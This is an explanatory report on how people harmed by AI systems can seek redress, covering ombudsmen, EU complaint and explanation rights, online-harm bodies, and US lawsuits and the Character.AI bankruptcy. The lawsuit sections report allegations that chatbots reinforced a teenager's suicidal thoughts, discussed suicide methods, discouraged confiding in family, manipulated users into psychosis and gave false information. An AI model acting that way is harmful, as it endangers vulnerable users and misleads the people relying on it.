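1. **Complaint to the firm.** The customer complains to the firm first. It normally has eight weeks to give a final response, and she then has six months to go to the ombudsman.
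2. **Intake.** She fills in a form or phones. She pays nothing and doesn't need a lawyer. It generally takes one to two months to assign the case to an investigator.
3. **Investigation.** The investigator asks the firm for its side and requests documents from both parties, usually with a two-week deadline.
4. **Initial assessment.** The investigator tells both sides who is right and why, and what the firm should do. If both agree, the case is over. Most cases end here.
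5. **Review.** Either side can ask an ombudsman to look at the whole case afresh. An ombudsman who is inclined to reach a different result may first issue a provisional decision, so that both sides can comment.
6. **Final decision.** If the customer accepts it by the deadline, the firm must comply, and she probably can't sue over the same complaint. If she rejects it, the firm owes her nothing under the decision, but she may still be able to go to court.

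Only the customer can refuse the final decision. She doesn't choose the remedy, but being able to refuse it gives her more control than she would have in court.

The ombudsman can order a firm to correct its mistake, for example by reinstating an insurance policy, or to pay compensation for financial loss, distress and inconvenience. For complaints referred in 2025/26 about events since April 2019, the most it could award was £445,000, a limit that rises with inflation. It can recommend that the firm pay more than the limit but cannot order it to.

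Firms pay for the service through a levy and case fees. A firm's first three complaints in a year are free, and each one after that costs £650, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*. The firm pays the fee even if it wins, which gives it a reason to settle small complaints early, including some it could have defended.

The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 complaints in the year to March 2026, resolved more than 224,000 and upheld 30% of those, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year* (2026). Upholding a complaint means changing the outcome in the complainant's favour, which the service did in roughly 67,000 cases.

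For April to June 2026, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) reported 53,600 new complaints and an uphold rate of 26%, or 30% without a batch of cases about commission on car loans. It closed 51% of cases within three months of starting to investigate.

People seem able to bring successful complaints without professional help. In 2024/25 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2025) upheld about 37% of the cases that consumers brought directly and 27% of those from professional representatives. Representatives may still help, because they brought many complaints of the same few kinds, which could explain their lower rate. But the figures are encouraging for people who can't afford one.

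Some AI harms already fall within this system. If a bank's software rejects someone's loan application, she can complain as a would-be customer. The ombudsman then decides whether the bank treated her fairly, and can often do so without finding out what went wrong inside the model. But a complainant needs a recognised relationship with the firm. Someone who had never dealt with a bank might not qualify if its fraud software wrongly matched her face.

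The ombudsman decides complaints by what is "fair and reasonable" in all the circumstances. The ombudsman considers the law, regulators' rules and good industry practice, but none of these settles the matter alone, so an ombudsman can recognise a failure that a court would not. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed narrowing this test by requiring the ombudsman to find that a firm had acted fairly if it had complied with the financial regulator's rules. This would shift much of the power to define failure from the ombudsman, who hears the customer's complaint, to the regulator.

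### Perceived fairness and effects on firms

In *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts* (2016), legal scholar Naomi Creutzfeldt and Ben Bradford surveyed users of British ombudsmen and found that those who thought the procedure was fair were more willing to accept the decision. But a survey taken after the decision can't rule out that some people thought the procedure was unfair because they had lost.

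*What do we expect from an ombudsman?* (Creutzfeldt, 2016) compared users in Britain and Germany and found that some expected an advocate or an ally. An ombudsman is supposed to be neutral, so even a careful investigation was likely to disappoint these people. A few become organised opponents, and *The "Ombuds Watchers"* (Gill and Creutzfeldt, 2018) examines such groups. Some of New Zealand's mesh patients came to distrust complaint bodies in a similar way after institutions had dismissed their injuries.

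An AI ombudsman could avoid some of this disappointment by explaining to complainants at first contact that it is neutral, and by paying for a separate adviser to take their side.

There is less evidence about whether ombudsmen improve firms' behaviour, though there are several ways they could. Case fees make complaints costly for firms, the British service publishes complaint figures for individual companies, and the financial regulator requires firms to look for recurring problems in the complaints they receive. But Sharon Gilad's study of the service, *Accountability or Expectations Management?* (2008), describes how it also worked to persuade complainants to expect less. A firm can lose many individual cases without changing anything if most dissatisfied customers never get as far as a ruling.

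The uphold rate alone can't show whether firms have begun to treat customers better, because it also changes with the mix of cases, as the car-loan complaints showed. It fell from 34% in 2024/25 to 30% a year later, which could reflect better treatment, a different mix of cases, or both.

### Deciding a case or taking it into account

An ombudsman owes every eligible complainant an answer about her own case, which gives her standing, meaning a right to be heard and answered. A regulator may collect complaints mainly to learn where to look for problems, which is also useful but does not give the complainant that right.

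In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an agency duty, which runs through an institution's own chain of command, from a right that an affected person can invoke. An institution may have a binding duty to an affected person that she cannot enforce.

EU law contains both kinds of complaint. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who believes that an organisation has misused her personal data can complain to the national data protection authority. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate and tell her the outcome. If she hears nothing for three months, she can take the authority to court. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that judges can fully review the authority's decision. The authority still has some discretion over the remedy, and it can't award her compensation.

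Article 85 of the AI Act is weaker. Anyone with grounds to think somebody has infringed the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, which must handle the complaint under its own procedures. But the Act requires only that complaints be "taken into account" in the authority's surveillance work. An authority could log a hundred complaints about one hiring system, inspect the developer and impose a fine without deciding whether the system had wronged any of the complainants.

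This right is modest because, according to Recital 170 in the Act's preamble, EU and national law already provide effective remedies, which Article 85 leaves intact. That is partly true. A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination, for example, but such remedies are much harder to use if she doesn't know how the software reached its result.

A complaint under Article 85 also requires an infringement, so harm alone is not enough. Suppose Lipps had been arrested in Europe after a search with Clearview's software. The Act bans the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, so she could complain about how Clearview obtained its photos. But the false match and her months in jail would not by themselves be an infringement. The EU has postponed most of the rules on accuracy and human oversight that might apply to the match.

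### The AI Office's complaint tool

A complainant must also find the right authority. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has its own online complaint form for two kinds of AI system (PPC Land, 2026). These are systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside one of the largest platforms or search engines, such as Instagram or Google Search. National authorities handle complaints about most other systems.

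Someone harmed by ChatGPT would therefore normally go to the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its model. Someone harmed by another company's therapy app that runs on the same model would go to an authority in her own country. She may not know which model the app uses, and she shouldn't need to know that to complain.

The European Commission requires complainants to give their name, contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. They get a reference number. The AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit, and may pass it to a national authority if they agree. It does not promise to decide their case or to tell them what it did about a complaint within its remit.

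The form also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Companies that build products on these models can complain about breaches of those articles through a separate channel. For example, a marketing firm that can't get technical documents from its model supplier can file a formal complaint. A bereaved parent who thinks the same supplier neglected its safety tests can't use either form. She could still write to the AI Office, but there is no procedure designed for complaints like hers.

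### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure are exempt, and other laws may restrict the right.

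An explanation helps a person harmed by a decision act on it, but does not itself reverse the decision or compensate her. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that its software relied on a debt she never had, she can correct the record, apply again or sue.

The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules has made it unclear when this right takes effect. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk appear to be among those postponed until December 2027. A deployer can argue that no system falls under Article 86 until then. A court might disagree, since the Act already contains the list of uses, but few rejected applicants will want to pay for a test case.

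The delay also affects a duty that makes the right usable. Under the postponed chapter, deployers of listed systems that make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people about the system.

The GDPR fills part of the gap. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. This right mainly concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement, so an employer whose recruiter reviews the software's ranking before rejecting anyone could claim that it doesn't apply.

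### Three bodies for online harm

Three newer bodies deal with online content. They were not designed for AI, but some of the content they handle is already made with AI.

Singapore's Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026. AsiaOne's *Victims of online harms can turn to Online Safety Commission for help* (2026) explains that the law behind it lists 13 kinds of harm and that the commission has started with five: intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse, harassment, stalking, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to harm them). Victims of harassment or stalking must complain to the platform first and can turn to the commission if the platform has not responded adequately within 24 hours. Victims of the other three can go directly to the commission. Only citizens, permanent residents and holders of long-term passes can report.

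The commissioner can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of an online group or the platform to act. If a platform disobeys, the commissioner can block access to it or have its app removed, and prosecutors can charge it. Anyone who receives an order has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and can then appeal to a committee for a fee of 200 Singapore dollars.

A victim can separately sue the poster, the administrator or the platform. Courts must award at least 5,000 Singapore dollars for each image in cases of intimate image abuse or image-based child abuse, and platforms are liable for at most 500,000 dollars per set of proceedings. If the commission knows who an anonymous abuser is, it can also tell the victim, which removes one of the main obstacles to suing over a deepfake.

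This is a good model for harms that worsen within hours. A fake nude image can reach a whole school before an ordinary investigation has begun, so removing it quickly matters more at first than a full finding of fault. The procedure is less suited to a wrongful benefits decision, where there is no post to remove. The commission has also been open for only five months, which is too short to judge how reliably it acts.

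The EU's Digital Services Act created out-of-court dispute bodies. National regulators certify them, and users can choose any certified body that covers their platform, language and type of dispute. They can challenge the removal of their own posts or the platform's refusal to remove something they reported. Users pay little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow the decision.

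One of these bodies, the Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, reported receiving almost 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, about a third of them within its remit, and issuing more than 1,500 decisions. Over three-quarters of the decisions went against the platform. Many of these were default decisions, made because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the figure reflects platforms' failure to cooperate as much as their mistakes. A default rule is still valuable, because without one a company could defeat a complaint by not responding.

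Meta set up the third body, the Oversight Board, in 2020 and funds it through a trust. The board can order Meta to restore or remove individual posts on Facebook, Instagram or Threads. It can also recommend policy changes, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but need not adopt them. In 2023 the board received almost 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions, overturning Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. The board chooses its cases and looks for difficult and important ones, so the 90% figure is not Meta's general error rate.

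An individual's appeal to the board has very little chance of being selected, but a selected case can help people who never appealed. In July 2024 the board ruled on AI-generated nude images of two public figures, one from India and one from the United States. A user had reported the Indian image, but Meta's system had automatically closed both the report and the appeal. Meta removed the image only after the board took an interest. The board warned that Meta had relied on news coverage to identify such images, which was little help to victims who are not famous.

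The table compares these bodies with the ones described earlier.

| Body | Who can complain | Must it decide each eligible case? | Does the decision bind the company? | Can it award money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Ombudsman Service (UK) | Customers and some others connected to a firm | Yes | Yes, if the complainant accepts | Yes, up to a limit |
| AI Office complaint tool (EU) | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | No | Any enforcement does, but it need not address the complainant's case | No |
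| Online Safety Commission (Singapore) | Victims who are citizens or long-term residents | It assesses reports but has discretion over orders | Yes, subject to appeal | No, but courts can |
| Digital Services Act dispute bodies (EU) | Platform users, including those who report content | Yes, once it accepts the dispute | No | No binding award |
| Oversight Board | Users of Meta's platforms | No | Yes, on the particular post | No |

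None of the three online bodies would help someone whom a chatbot falsely described as a criminal in a private conversation, because nobody posted anything and the company made no content decision that the person could appeal.

### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Several researchers have proposed an ombudsman to cover such gaps. A 2022 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argued that anyone harmed by an AI system should be able to complain to the agency that oversees it, or take legal action. The white paper recommended an ombudsman who would act as an "independent arbiter" and keep a public record of AI incidents, according to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*. It also recommended letting consumer groups and researchers bring actions, because they had uncovered most of the known harms.

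Combining the two jobs makes sense because an arbiter who sees every complaint is well placed to spot patterns. The ombudsman would have to remove identifying details before publishing anything, or people would hesitate to complain about a chatbot that had encouraged a delusion.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, recommended in 2023 that the government consider an AI ombudsman. Later proposals would either add AI expertise to existing ombudsmen or create a specialist office that works with them. Bills have not gone as far. The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Lord Holmes reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025, would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators and look for gaps in the law, but the authority would not decide individual complaints.

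One objection to a new complaint body for AI is that it would overlap with existing ones. Banks, hospitals, councils and police forces in many countries already have complaint bodies, and most harm from AI happens in a setting that one of them covers. Some have shown that they can handle AI. In 2021 Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman, which despite its name is a regulator with power to give orders, dealt with police who had tried Clearview to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse. It ordered the police to notify the people concerned, where their identities were known, and to ask Clearview to erase the data. Without that notice, those people would probably never have known to complain.

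A new AI ombudsman could also make it harder to complain. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage might have to choose between a financial ombudsman, a data protection authority, an equality body and the AI ombudsman, and each could send her to another. A single place to file would be better, with staff who pass each case to the right body and make sure that body accepts it. The AI ombudsman would decide only cases that no other body covers, including many complaints about chatbots and image generators. It could also lend its engineers to the other bodies.

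An ombudsman's investigator can read the records a bank keeps of a customer's account, but access to an AI system's technical records is harder to arrange. To investigate a chatbot, the investigator would need the same logs and version records as a company's own review, and the deployer may not have them. An AI ombudsman would therefore need power over the developer as well as the deployer, including the power to stop either from deleting records.

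An AI ombudsman would also need a way to deal with companies that do not respond. The Financial Ombudsman Service can decide on the evidence it has when a party misses a deadline, and the Appeals Centre's default decisions go further. An AI ombudsman could presume that the complainant's account is correct if a company fails to produce records it should have kept. In many cases it could establish what the system did, whether the company had promised or tested for something better, and what the person lost, without having to explain exactly why the model produced an answer.

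The last objection is that AI companies may gain influence over an ombudsman they pay for. In *Exchange without capture* (2008), Gilad concluded that the Financial Ombudsman Service had dealt with the financial industry without being captured by it. But thousands of firms share the cost of that service, while a handful of developers might supply most of an AI ombudsman's income. Parliament or a regulator would have to set the fees, appoint the ombudsman for a fixed term and make payment compulsory, so that no company could threaten to withdraw.

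The volume of complaints could be a problem too. If an AI ombudsman received as many complaints as the Oversight Board did in 2023, it would have almost twice as many cases as the Financial Ombudsman Service resolved last year. At £650 each, the case fees would total about £260 million. Most of those complaints would probably concern rude, useless or mildly wrong answers. The ombudsman could require people to complain to the company first, except in emergencies, and decide only cases involving a serious loss, but it should still count the others.

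### How common rights to redress are

The broadest survey, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), covers 135 countries. Local researchers looked for laws, policies, strategies and guidelines on AI, and for evidence that governments had acted, between November 2023 and September 2025. They found an adopted framework that addressed redress in 58 countries (43%) and a government initiative on redress in 24%, including countries that had no framework.

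Europe had the widest coverage of any large region, with frameworks in 78% of countries, compared with 33% in Africa, 30% in Asia and Oceania and 21% in South and Central America. The survey found no government initiatives on redress in South and Central America or the Caribbean.

These figures overstate how many people can get something put right. A non-binding strategy that recommends redress counts as a framework, just as an enforceable law does. Much of Europe's coverage comes from EU law, including the AI Act. People can complain under the Act, but the complaint leads to no decision, and they may not be able to use its right to an explanation until late 2027. The survey period ended before that postponement.

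Some of the laws it found are stronger than the averages suggest. A 2025 code in Kyrgyzstan lets people object to automated decisions and appeal to a regulator or a court. Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law lets them ask for human intervention and contest decisions made entirely by machines. The existence of these rights does not show whether anyone has managed to use them.

Gaikwad and colleagues studied far fewer places in more detail. They read 49 documents from 19 American states, published between 2020 and 2026, and interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI. Because 31 of the documents come from North Carolina and the other 18 states have only one report each, the study can't show how common redress rights are across the country. It is mainly a close reading of North Carolina's rules for its state government's own AI systems, as they stood on 8 September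 2026.

Those rules require agencies to keep inventories of their AI systems, monitor them and notify people who may be affected. But the policy that requires notice also states that it creates no enforceable right, so residents can't use it to demand notice. Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI-specific right in effect to challenge or correct a decision that the state had made with an AI system. In July 2026 the state published a plan with advisory recommendations for a public feedback channel by December 2026, disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027 and, by the end of 2027, staff to whom residents could take concerns.

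Colorado has gone further with private companies. Its new law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives consumers notice, correction and human review of certain automated decisions. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so if a company ignores a consumer's request, the consumer will have to persuade that office to act.

Benefit claimants in North Carolina can appeal a refusal at a county hearing, then at a state hearing and finally in court, and they can see their case file. These appeals existed before the state's AI rules and cover wrong decisions whatever the cause.

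## Lawsuits and settlements over AI harm

A lawsuit is slower and more expensive than a complaint to an ombudsman, but a court can do more to a company that refuses to cooperate. It can compel the company to hand over documents, publicly find that the company did wrong, and enforce an order the company opposes. A person who settles gives up the public finding and the enforceable order, unless the settlement provides for them. Nearly every case over a chatbot's part in a death or injury has settled or is still undecided.

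### How a case proceeds

In the United States, where families have brought most of these cases, a lawsuit begins with a complaint that sets out what the harmed person alleges and what she wants. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. At that stage the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid legal claim. If they would, the case moves to *discovery*, where each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A trial comes last, and the parties can settle at any point before it.

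Discovery is particularly useful against an AI company because the company holds the chat logs, the safety tests and any internal warnings. Megan Garcia, whose case is described below, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that a chatbot company had refused to let her see her son's last messages, calling them trade secrets. A judge can order a company to hand over such material, but often on condition that the family keeps it confidential.

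Lawyers in American injury cases usually take a share of the compensation, often about a third, instead of charging by the hour. A family without savings can therefore sue, but only if the likely award is large enough to interest a lawyer. The family must also prove that the AI system caused the harm, which is especially hard after a suicide. The defence can point to earlier illness, trouble at school or other websites, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot.

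### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them created by other users. Its two founders left Google to start the company, Character Technologies. They returned to Google in September 2024 as part of a deal in which Google paid $2.7 billion, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

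Garcia sued on 22 October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The defendants were the company behind the chatbot, its founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records for an app company, reports their main arguments that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case and that an app is not a product under product liability law. Google also argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

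On 20 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed Alphabet as a defendant and threw out a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let the rest of the case go ahead. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she accepted that the chatbot company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

Conway's decision on product liability may matter more to other families. In a strict liability claim, the harmed person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. This distinction is clear for a missing age check but much less clear for a chatbot that responds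 warmly to talk of suicide, because its designers influenced that behaviour and yet the harm came through words.

No court answered these questions. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agreement covered several families' lawsuits. The plaintiffs dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October 2026, almost two years after Garcia had filed it. The terms are not on the docket. Other judges may follow or ignore Conway's ruling, which established only that Garcia's allegations deserved a hearing.

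### The bankruptcy and unresolved claims

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, one day after a referee had approved the individual settlements. It owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A request from Disney may also have contributed. Park (2026), in *Disney Wants Character.AI’s Tech Without Its Lawsuits*, relays a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file so that Disney could acquire some of its technology without the legal trouble.

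A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most private lawsuits against a company over earlier events. People with unresolved claims must submit them to the bankruptcy court instead. They normally rank as unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Government agencies can continue some enforcement cases, but they must also collect any money through the bankruptcy.

She will also find it hard to pursue whoever buys the business. According to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. The opening bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, sought more protection. The contract it signed in November called for a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes, according to *Character.ai's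 $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

The auction raised more than the company had first expected. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, and that Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that belong to the company. Together the bids roughly equal the lower limit of the company's debts, so harmed people with valid claims could recover something. How much depends on the true size of the debts, the lawyers' fees and how many people file. The court has not yet approved either sale and will consider them on 7 and 8 December.

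Google is a more promising defendant. It isn't bankrupt, and Conway had let the claims against it proceed. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a bankruptcy plan generally can't release a third party such as Google from claims without the claimants' consent. But a new plaintiff would have to prove what Google contributed to the app, and Garcia's case settled before the court could test that.

People who have not yet connected an injury with the app are in the worst position. The company published notice of the sale on its blog on 5 November. Objections were due in writing at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, by 18 November, so a parent who read about the sale two weeks after the notice had missed the deadline.

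### What happens to the chats

Character Technologies also planned to auction its users' conversations. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out the objections of a coalition of 42 attorneys general. The records covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Each conversation was linked to a profile, an IP address and, for some users, a risk score the company had assigned. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow the company's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data.

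The first draft contract omitted all nine conditions the attorneys general had set for any sale, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). The version signed on 16 November contained some promises about consent and age checks, but these expire when the sale closes. The judge did require the company to reveal who was behind Smirks and Pangs. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré's second article, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

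After the auction, the company announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. Adults' chats will move with the app so that adults can keep using it. The concession is a real gain for children, though it probably does not protect minors who registered with a false age. It followed pressure from public officials, and users had almost no part in the proceedings.

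Lucy Thomson, a consumer privacy ombudsman, has been part of the case since 18 November. She advises the judge on how the sale would affect users' privacy. She doesn't decide individual complaints, despite her title.

Deleting the excluded minors' chats would protect the privacy of most of the children, but a family that later wanted to sue Google would need its own child's conversations as evidence. Google's announcement does not explain what will happen to the excluded records. The court could order Google to keep a sealed copy for a fixed period and to tell parents how to request their child's part of it.

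The models are a further problem because the company trained them on users' conversations. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting a chat does not remove what a model learned from it, and that the judge should pause the sale until it is clear how the models were built. Kentucky's attorney general has alleged that the company trained on disclosures from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. If that is true, the buyer will receive models that the company had no right to make.

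### The cases against OpenAI

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. The review relies on federal dockets and attorneys general's websites, so it could have missed a state court ruling, although the first such verdict would be hard to overlook. The table lists allegations separately from court decisions.

| Case | Who sued | Main allegation | Court decisions |
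|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Florida, 2024) | A mother | Character.AI caused her son's death | Most claims could proceed; then settled |
| A.F. (Texas, 2024) | Two parents | Character.AI was a defective product that harmed their children | None on the merits; settled |
| Raine (California, 2025) | Parents | ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide | No finding of liability |
| Habib (California, October 2026) | Family of a 15-year-old | Conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide | None yet |
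| Hill and Works (California, October 2026) | Two users | ChatGPT manipulated them into psychosis | None yet |
| Florida (June 2026) and at least six other states (October 2026) | Attorneys general | OpenAI broke consumer-protection law | None by 25 October |

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had discussed methods of suicide with him. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the product, that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

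More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). A San Francisco court is handling many of the California cases together, and Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group that helps represent the plaintiffs, expects the three October cases to join them. This lets lawyers argue common questions once, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o before its release. A family with little money benefits from documents that other families' lawyers have obtained, but it has less control over the pace and which case goes to trial first.

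In one of the states' cases, Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable and is seeking penalties that could run into billions of dollars. But an attorney general doesn't represent any particular family and can settle without asking one.

### Terms of service

Companies also use their contracts with users to limit claims. An *arbitration clause* requires the user to take a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no jury, no public hearing and very limited rights of appeal. In 2025, OpenAI's American terms included such a clause, though new users could opt out within 30 days. The terms also limited the company's liability to $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

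One of the mothers in the Texas case told the Senate subcommittee that Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15, and that those terms limited its liability to $100. The company denied ever offering her $100 or arguing that her case was worth no more than that. Regardless of the cap, the family had to spend time on a dispute about where it could bring its claim.

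These clauses have limits. Minors can often cancel their contracts, and courts are reluctant to let companies exclude liability for serious injuries. Someone who never used the product has not accepted its terms, so non-users are, unusually, better off here. For example, no terms of service would limit a claim by Lipps against Clearview AI.

Warnings can help defeat a claim even where no contract applies. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes and the journalist had not believed the accusation. Walters also could not show any loss. A person whose employer or neighbours believed such a story would have a better case, but she would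 first have to learn what the chatbot had told them.

### A small claim against Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada was far simpler. After his grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline then refused his application because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, and he took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes online and does not require a lawyer.

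Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. The airline also relied on its contract terms but had not supplied the relevant part. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

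The airline had owed its customer accurate information, the screenshot established the error, and the loss could be calculated by subtraction, so nobody needed to find out why the chatbot had produced the answer. The award was tiny and does not bind other courts. But Moffatt obtained a public finding of fault about 15 months after the flight, while Garcia did not get one in two years. Small-claims procedures suit AI errors of this kind, where the harmed person knows which company to blame and has a record of what the system told them. They can't order a redesign, and they don't help a family that needs thousands of internal documents.

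### What families asked for, and who decided

Plaintiffs say in their complaints what remedy they think is right, and many want the product changed. The Raines asked for damages and for an order requiring OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls, end conversations about methods of self-harm, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The Texas parents wanted Character.AI taken offline until the company could show it had fixed the dangers. Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died, accepts that AI will help cure cancer but questions why a chatbot should hold conversations with 15-year-olds at all.

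Character Technologies announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued. In 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in 2026 it described further protections for users who mention self-harm, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines filed their case. Given the timing, the lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, though regulators, journalists and legislators were also pressing both companies.

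The companies made these changes voluntarily and decided what they would include. In *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for a legal duty of care towards children. It warns that companies can quietly withdraw voluntary commitments like these when they no longer suit the business. Smirks and Pangs has said it is committed to high safety standards, but its November contract did not bind it to any particular safety rules after the sale.

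A settlement can be enforceable if the harmed person insists on it. Detroit's 2024 agreement with Robert Williams gave him $300,000 and barred the police from making arrests based on a face match alone. It also required an audit of past cases in which officers had used face matches to obtain warrants, and a federal court kept the power to enforce the terms for four years. The ACLU represented Williams, and his opponent was a public body. A bereaved family facing medical bills may reasonably prefer a larger payment to a public agreement, and a company will often pay extra for secrecy. That choice leaves later families to discover the same facts again.

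Each claimant also has less influence in a large settlement. The agreement with Character Technologies and Google was a "global settlement" with numerous claimants. American professional rules require each client's informed consent to a joint settlement, so each family could in principle refuse, but defendants often make such offers conditional on nearly everyone accepting. For a child's claim, a judge or referee must usually approve the terms as well. A California probate court approved the overall agreement in July 2026. Court approval protects children from bad terms, but it doesn't give anyone outside the case a chance to comment on whether the product is safe.

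Lawyers have started to treat drafting orders against technology companies as its own subject, and Tech Justice Law published *Designing Technology Remedies* in May 2026. These orders are difficult to write because the products keep changing. The October cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so an order to repair that model would achieve little. An order would have to specify behaviour, such as how often any current model may fail a test of conversations about suicide, and name someone outside the company to run the test. Harmed people could help write those tests because they know how the conversations developed.

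The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has imposed a more drastic remedy. Jones describes a 2022 order that required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its Kurbo app to destroy any models built with personal information collected through Kurbo from children under 13. An earlier order against Everalbum, a photo app, did the same for models built with users' biometric data. The attorneys general cited such orders in the Character.AI case. Destroying a model removes the benefit of unlawful data, which no payment to a single family does, but in this case it would also reduce what the bankrupt company could sell to pay its creditors. The people harmed by Character.AI could therefore have reasons both to want the model destroyed and to want it sold.

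### Europe's two directives

In 2022, the European Commission proposed two directives to make such lawsuits easier, only one of which passed. Directives are laws that member states must write into their own national law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered claims based on fault. If the developer or deployer of a high-risk system refused a harmed person's request for evidence, a court could have ordered its disclosure even before she sued. If she showed that the defendant had breached a relevant duty, the court could often have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Critics had argued that the directive would add another layer of rules for companies that already faced the AI Act.

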